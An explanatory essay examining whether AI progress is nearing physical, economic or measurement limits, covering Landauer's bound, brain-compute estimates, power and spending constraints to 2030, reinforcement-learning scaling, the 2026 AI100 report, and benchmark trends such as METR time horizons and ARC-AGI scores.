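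Physics does set a minimum energy for some kinds of computing. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1, so the machine keeps no record of its earlier value. *Brain Efficiency* explains that physics conserves information, so the lost bit has to pass into the surroundings, which creates waste heat.

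At 27°C, or 300 kelvins, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A B200 chip running at full speed uses about 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per 16-bit operation, roughly 150 million times as much. But each operation erases many bits. If it erases between 100 and 1,000, the chip uses very roughly 150,000 to 1.5 million times the minimum.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chips could improve about a hundredfold with the present kind of technology, and about a millionfold if they came close to Landauer's bound. Chips couldn't reach the bound in practice, because a bit held in place by so little energy would often flip by accident. The bound applies only to erasing information, so a reversible computer, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle use less energy, but nobody has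 built a practical one.

The brain runs on about 20 watts. Landauer's bound is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, and at body temperature it allows at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second on that power. Human brains already work within this limit, so the bound can't rule out a machine that does the same things on 20 watts. Machines also don't have to be that efficient, since a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains.

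Dettmers thinks human brains have reached an energy limit, because a pregnant woman could not absorb enough nutrients to support two larger brains. If he is right, the limit depends on how much food one body can process, so it doesn't apply to a data center powered by the electricity grid.

### How much computing a brain does

Joe Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of the brain's computing power in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. One of his methods multiplies three numbers:

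1. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons.
2. Each synapse receives a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second on average.
3. Reproducing the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP.

One estimate puts the brain's computation at between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. An Nvidia B200 chip can do about twice that, using 50 times as much power as a brain. At the top of the range, matching one brain would take 45 of these chips.

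*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* lowers Carlsmith's estimate and concludes that one gaming GPU would probably be plenty for AGI. It also argues that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes. Nobody can test this without a program that learns and thinks as well as a person.

By the same figures, a brain doing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second does roughly 10²⁴ FLOP over thirty years of learning (about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds). Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

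| Brain's FLOP per second | Total over 30 years | Grok 4's training compared with this |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000 times as much |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 times as much |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 times as much |

By all these estimates, training Grok 4 used more computation than a person performs by age 30. Yet Grok 4 could not do everything a 30-year-old can, so it lacked something besides computing power.

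This sum leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before it started to learn. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history had together done about 10⁴¹ FLOP. If engineers had to repeat evolution's search, they would need 200 trillion times as much computing as Grok 4's training took. But they can design things deliberately and copy ideas from existing brains, so the true requirement could be anywhere between the two totals, or below the lower one.

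The calculation also counts the operations available without measuring how good the machine's algorithm is. A better algorithm can replace thousands of years of computing with a fraction of a second, as in the problem of splitting coins into equal piles. Someone who thinks that chips will hold machines below human level therefore has to argue that machines' learning methods are worse than the brain's, and will remain so by more than extra computing power can make up.

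### Power, chips and money to 2030

Companies could run short of electricity, factories or money long before chips approach Landauer's bound. These economic limits depend on what people are willing to build and pay for.

In 2024 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4, would probably be feasible by 2030. They found that electricity was the tightest constraint. If chip production were the only limit, a run could reach about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

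The data centres now under construction make the estimate look reasonable. With cooling and other equipment, a B200 needs about two kilowatts, so a gigawatt can run half a million of them. At 20% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, those chips could do 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. All 60 gigawatts under construction, about an eighth of average electricity use in the United States, could do 1.2 × 10²⁹. Nobody will use all these data centres for one training run, because they belong to competing companies and will spend much of their time serving customers. But the calculation leaves out later data centres and gains from better chips and software.

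SemiAnalysis considers 2028 less certain than 2027, and says the biggest single risk to construction in the United States is a prolonged freeze on permits in Texas. Such a freeze would be a serious obstacle for a few years, but a government can lift it.

Supplier capacity takes longer to expand. At about $40 billion per gigawatt, including chips, adding 50 gigawatts in a year would cost around $2 trillion. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that spending on that scale needs matching output of turbines, transformers and copper wire. Their manufacturers would have to build new factories, which pay for themselves only if demand lasts 10 to 30 years. Many have lost money by expanding for earlier booms and don't expect AGI, so they could decide not to build even though nothing physical prevents them.

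Money is probably the clearest limit on growth in computing power. The computing power used for the largest training runs has grown roughly fourfold a year. If chips deliver 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, a little faster than the comparison of the V100 and the B200 suggests, spending on the largest run must grow about 2.9-fold a year to keep up. Training Grok 4 cost about half a billion dollars. At that rate, the largest run would cost nearly $100 billion after five years, and few companies could pay nearly three times that the year after.

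If spending then stopped growing, computing power would still grow 1.4-fold a year, but a tenfold increase would take about seven years instead of 20 months. This slowdown could delay human-level AI for a long time if reaching it takes many more tenfold increases, but it wouldn't by itself prevent it.

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) warned that deep learning's demand for computing power would soon constrain its progress again. Specialised chips and higher spending had eased this constraint over the previous decade, and they have continued to ease it since. The warning may still come true when spending growth slows.

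### Ord on the cost of reinforcement learning

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that improving AI models through reinforcement learning already takes very large increases in computing. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he examined graphs that OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model. Raising o1's accuracy on a school mathematics competition from about 20% to 80% took roughly 100 times as much computing at inference, or 10,000 times as much for reinforcement learning.

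Ord combined this with estimates that using 1,000 times as much computing at inference helps about as much as using 100 times as much in pre-training, which is roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. To get the same benefit from reinforcement learning alone, a developer would need 1,000 × 1,000, or a million, times as much computing for that training.

Companies could afford huge increases in reinforcement learning at first because they were spending so little on it. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pre-training, spending ten times as much on it raises the total cost of training by only 9%. Once the two cost the same, as xAI indicated they did for Grok 4, the same tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord concludes that the cheap gains are mostly over.

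Ord's figures come from one company's graphs of an early model on one test, so the factor of a million is very uncertain. Devvrit Khatri and colleagues studied the question more systematically in 2025, using over 400,000 hours of GPU time. They found that each recipe for reinforcement learning approached a performance ceiling as computing power increased, and that some recipes had higher ceilings than others. This supports Ord's view that adding computing power eventually stops helping, but it also means that a better recipe can improve results when more computing power no longer does.

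The cost per attempt can fall too. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning is spent generating the model's answers. This is inference, the stage where Fu found utilisation below 10%, so software that makes models cheaper to run will also make this training cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of running a model with a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. These prices also reflect changes in profit margins and the use of smaller models, so they overstate how much the cost of training any particular model is falling.

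### Getting more from the same computing power

Better algorithms could also make up for slower growth in hardware. By one estimate, they cut the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, or a factor of about 2.5 each year. If that continued while chips improved by a factor of 1.4 a year and spending stayed flat, the effective amount of computing would grow 3.5 times a year, and a tenfold increase would take less than two years.

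In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out what produced the factor of 22,000. When they removed important innovations from small models one at a time, they could explain a factor of less than ten. Most of the rest seemed to come from improvements whose benefits grow with the size of the training run, above all the change from older recurrent networks to transformers. So the average gain of 2.5 times a year may depend on a few rare inventions, and it may overstate how much small developers have gained. Research on algorithms also needs computing power for experiments, so it could slow when spending does.

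Forethought thinks software could eventually improve by a factor of about a trillion, which would take 30 years at the past rate. But Dettmers says transformers are already close to physically optimal and leave little room for improvement. His argument is about how efficiently a transformer moves and combines data on a chip, and a network could do that almost perfectly and still need far more examples than a child to learn the same thing.

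## Whether measured performance has levelled off

If shortages of text and computing power were already holding AI back, and nothing made up for them, test scores would rise less with each new model. In November 2026 a panel of experts reported that the main method behind recent progress was running into both shortages. Test scores have kept rising, but records of real work show slower gains. Human level here means performing computer tasks, from short programming jobs to research projects, at the level of the professionals who normally do them.

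### What the AI100 report claims

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project, asks a new panel every five years to assess the state of AI. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, chaired the panel of 12 that wrote the 2026 report, *AI Goes Mainstream*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that the panel thinks developers are short of new, high-quality data and that computing power for the leading models costs too much.

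The panel's own summary is milder than that headline. Lucy Smith (2026) reprints its 12 takeaways in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*. In the first, the panel credits scaling (using ever more computing power and data) with the main advances of the past five years. It also says scaling is "running into data and compute constraints", which are shifting the frontier towards reasoning and extra computing at inference.

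None of the takeaways is that AI has stopped improving. In the last one, the panel calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and expects just as many surprises in the next five if that pace continues. The claim is therefore about the supply and price of two inputs. According to Constantin, the panel expects developers to compensate for limits on these inputs with better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning.

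The panel also writes that "AI is not yet paying its way". If investors lost patience, spending on computing power could stop growing long before models reached any limit on their performance.

### The record on five measures

| Measure | What it tests | Earlier best | Recent best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many tests combined | 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
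| ARC-AGI-2 | Finding the rule behind puzzles with coloured grids | Under 5% (early 2025) | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning unfamiliar games without instructions | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, spring 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics problems | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
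| METR's 50% time horizon | Length of software task that a model completes half the time | About 3 hours (GPT-5, August 2025) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026) |

Epoch AI's index gives models more credit for doing well on harder tests. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The scale has no marked human level, so it can show that models are improving but not how close they are to it.

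ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests that are easy for people and hard for machines, runs both ARC-AGI tests. It scores ARC-AGI-3 by comparing the number of actions a system takes in each game with the number people need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two ARC-AGI-3 scores on the same day. It scored 62.7% in the Standard set-up, where every company's model uses the same harness, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter set-up, where it could also use OpenAI's features for managing its context. ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models. But the Provider Adapter score is better evidence on whether performance has reached a ceiling, because the extra 37 points came from changing the harness, not the model.

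The two FrontierMath scores aren't for identical sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems, which left Tier 4 with 43 problems instead of 50. Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated, meaning its scores no longer separate better models from worse ones.

METR, a research organisation, times people on software tasks and runs models on the same tasks. It fits a curve to each model's success rate as the tasks get longer, and the model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic gives a more recent doubling time of about four months.

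The index implies a similar rate. Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) uses Epoch AI's rule of thumb that a five-point rise in the index corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon. A rise of fourteen points a year would then multiply the horizon by about seven, so it would double about every four months.

Newer models have continued to improve. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, in the company's own results, the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

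METR has even found signs of acceleration. In a study of Anthropic, summarised by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI's own contribution to research caused most of the increase. However, it relied on Anthropic's internal index, and Anthropic redacted some of the findings. Naam adds that part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its competitors. There is therefore good evidence that test performance hasn't levelled off, but weaker evidence that progress has sped up across the industry.

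### Tests and real research

In September 2026 OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, a report on how its coding agents handled tasks from its researchers between January and July. Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, found the results much less impressive than the test scores. The agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of up to about 15 minutes. Their results in July were similar to the average for all seven months.

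OpenAI's next figures no longer looked flat. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimated that unaided success had risen between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Naam's response, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes slow growth instead of a flat line. He puts the 80% horizon at nine minutes for Google and about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. OpenAI had changed its method since September, so the 16 minutes can't be compared directly with the earlier 15. The success rate on long tasks can also double without changing the 80% horizon much, because that horizon depends on how often agents fail at short tasks.

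OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to the agents, as iXBT notes. This matters because the agents' success rate varied so much, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves finished models. The first row below uses those two rates, and the rest is invented:

| | Success at monitoring | Success at serving code | Monitoring's share of tasks | Overall success |
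|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 79% | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Same agent, easier work | 79% | 25% | 80% | 68% |
| Better agent, harder work | 89% | 35% | 30% | 51% |

In the second row, the average rises although the agent hasn't improved. In the third, it falls slightly although the agent has improved at both kinds of work. Researchers might well hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the agents, so Naam's flat line through July could have hidden some progress. The rise by October could also be partly due to a shift towards easier work.

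Naam's larger point is the gap between AI's performance on tests and at work. He calculates that the 80% horizon predicted from Epoch AI's index is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap comes from METR basing its task times on generally skilled programmers. Naam cites an estimate that a specialist may be up to ten times faster, so a three-hour task in METR's test might count as 18 minutes at OpenAI. Dividing by ten would still leave the predicted horizon three or four times the companies' figures.

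Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists other ways the tasks differ from real work, all of which METR acknowledges: a program scores every task, no task involves working with other agents, and few tasks limit resources or punish a single mistake. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that people at work may have to decide what needs doing and may disagree about whether someone did it well. Because developers can train models most easily on tasks that a program can check, scores on such tests could also rise faster than ability at the job.

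### Reliability and physical work

A model that completes a task half the time isn't much use to an employer who can't easily check the result. In December 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gave Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%.

This difference is too large to come only from small errors adding up over longer tasks. If the model were equally likely to fail in every minute of work, a 50% horizon of 289 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. The measured figure was less than a third of that, so the model must have failed many short tasks for reasons other than their length.

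Reliability on METR's tasks has also improved. According to Naam, by the spring of 2026 Claude Mythos Preview could succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about three hours. But an 80% success rate is still low for work with many linked steps, because mistakes add up, as they do in a long Tower of Hanoi solution.

AI is further behind at physical work. According to Computer Weekly's *Habilidades da IA aceleram, mais a confiança do público cai* (2026), Stanford's AI Index, a yearly review of the field, found that AI did poorly at household tasks despite doing well in controlled settings. An opinion piece, The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), suggests this is because AI does best where data is plentiful, feedback is quick and answers are clearly right or wrong. A program can test thousands of pieces of code in the time a robot takes to fold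 one shirt. Waymo's cars are an exception, but they needed a very large amount of driving.

The same edition of the AI Index includes other tasks on which people were far ahead. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* (2026) reports that the best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. On questions that required working through scientific papers, the best system scored 38.8% and experts with doctorates scored 83.5%.

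These scores are low, but they may still be rising. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5% in the spring of 2026 and passed 60% within six months. Researchers would have to test successive systems on the same tasks over several years to show that household robots or clock-reading models had levelled off.

### Why a line goes flat

Scores on a test can stop rising because models already answer nearly every question correctly, which is called saturation. Anthropic says that scores on SWE-bench, which tests models on fixing bugs in real software, rose from the low single digits to saturation in two years. On CORE-Bench, which asks models to reproduce the results of published research, they rose from about 20% to saturation in fifteen months.

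A test can become uninformative before a model passes every task in it. To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest. METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR now considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If the next few models all scored about 16 hours, we would learn little about whether they had improved.

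Mistakes in a test can also make performance seem to level off. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a version that people had checked, and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had faulty checks that reject correct solutions. A perfect programmer who had never seen the expected answers might therefore score only about 84% on the full test. As models approached that score, an observer could easily have concluded that they had reached the limit of their ability.

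Progress can also slow because an input becomes too expensive to keep increasing at the same rate. Suppose a model's error rate is 0.40 × C^−0.15, where C is the computing power used for training, relative to the first model. Under this formula, the error rate can keep falling towards zero, but halving it takes about 100 times as much computing power. That would take a little over three years at the recent fourfold yearly growth in computing power, but almost 14 years if spending levelled off and growth fell to 1.4-fold a year. On a graph of error rate against time, progress would then seem to have nearly stopped, even though each doubling of computing power would still cut the error rate by the same proportion.

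The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas think AI progress is becoming more expensive. The Noahpinion blog post *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises their finding that AI has advanced faster recently, but each further gain has cost more. So measured performance can keep rising while progress gets more expensive, as long as companies keep paying.

Sometimes one part of training levels off while measured performance keeps rising. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz discusses OpenAI's figures for its models' prediction error after pre-training, and sees little difference between GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5.2 (late 2025). Yet METR's time horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 6 hours for GPT-5.2. He attributes the progress in those years almost entirely to post-training and reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5, which was a larger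 model. Since GPT-5.3, pre-training has been improving again.

Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured prediction error produced the graph's shape. OpenAI measured it on only a small amount of text and had changed how its models split text into tokens. If the figures are right, though, prediction error plateaued for almost three years while the models' time horizon grew 90-fold.

### Two curves that look alike

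A true ceiling is hard to see early, even with a perfect test. Compare the formula above with one that has a ceiling:

- Without a ceiling: error = 0.40 × C^−0.15
- With a ceiling: error = 0.05 + 0.35 × C^−0.18

On the second curve, the error can never fall below 5%, however much computing power anyone adds. The differences in this table come from the unrounded figures:

| Computing power (C) | Error without a ceiling | Error with a ceiling | Difference in points |
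|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 0 |
| 10 | 28.3% | 28.1% | 0.2 |
| 100 | 20.0% | 20.3% | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 14.2% | 15.1% | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 10.0% | 11.7% | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.0% | 7.9% | 2.9 |

At first, the system with the ceiling does slightly better because its error falls faster. Over the first hundredfold increase in computing power, the curves stay within a quarter of a point of each other.

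No ordinary test could detect that. On a test of 500 questions, a system with a true error rate of 20% will typically score 1.8 percentage points too high or too low by chance. Researchers would need about 120,000 questions to make the difference between the curves twice the typical chance error when C is 100, about 6,000 when C is 1,000, and only 300 when C is a million. But if computing power grows fourfold a year, it takes five years to grow a thousandfold and ten to grow a millionfold.

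Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume researchers know both formulas exactly. In practice, researchers have to estimate the constants from the same noisy scores, and developers change their data and methods from one model to the next. So the steady rise in Epoch AI's index is good evidence that no ceiling is limiting models now, but it can't rule out a higher one.

Whether such a ceiling matters depends on how often people make mistakes. If people get 10% of the questions wrong, the system without the ceiling will match them after about a 10,000-fold increase in computing power, and the ceiling will delay the other system until about a 50,000-fold increase. If people get only 3% wrong, the system without the ceiling will match them after about a 30-million-fold increase, and the system with it never will.

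### Tests that could find a ceiling

Comparing one year's best model with the next year's can't show what limits performance, because developers change the size, data, training method and harness together. A better experiment would change one of these and hold the others fixed. For example, if more computing power doesn't help, researchers could keep it constant and add new data. If scores then rise, a shortage of data was the limit. Researchers would also have to try changing several factors at once, since more data may help only a model large enough to learn from it. ARC Prize's two set-ups are a small experiment of this kind, since they differ only in the harness.

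Researchers can also vary how much time they allow for a task. In its *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, METR gave seven machine-learning research tasks to AI agents and 61 human experts. The agents did better when everyone had two hours, but the people gained more from extra time. If METR had tested only at two hours, it would have placed the agents above human level without seeing that their results levelled off sooner. The method still applies, but the result is out of date because the models were o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

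METR has since tried the same thing with money. The Decoder, in *METR introduces a new metric*, describes a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 worth of work for each 1% increase in speed. It then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per attempt on a version that people had already improved many times. The AI models stopped being better value than people at budgets ranging from $0 to $3,300. The best two models gained only about 1% and 1.5%. Repeating the test with later models would show whether that budget was growing, and so whether AI was becoming more able to do expensive research.

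Tasks used to test whether performance has levelled off should be new, so that models can't have seen the answers in training, and independent experts should check them for mistakes. They should range from easy to very hard, so that a better model always has room to score higher. People should do the same tasks with the same tools and time, and results for specialists who know the project should be kept separate from those for capable newcomers. OpenAI could also keep a random sample of its researchers' tasks and give the same ones to every new model, so that changes in what researchers choose to delegate don't affect the trend.

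Forecasters should write down their predictions before the results come in. In the example of the two curves, someone who believed in the ceiling would predict an error rate of 15.1% after a thousandfold increase in computing power, and someone who didn't would predict 14.2%. They could agree beforehand on how many test questions they would need to tell the two predictions apart.

A forecast and the measurement used to check it also need to cover the same kind of tasks. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, implied that the best systems would complete 11-hour tasks 80% of the time by July 2026. The forecast was about tasks like METR's, on which Naam estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from that summer, has a horizon of about four hours. By that estimate, the forecast was less than three times too high. Naam calls it 44 times too high, but he is judging by OpenAI's internal work.

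Anyone forecasting a ceiling should also specify which improvements count. For example, a prediction that no model would pass 70% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of September 2026 would have been right about Astra in the Standard set-up but wrong in the Provider Adapter set-up.
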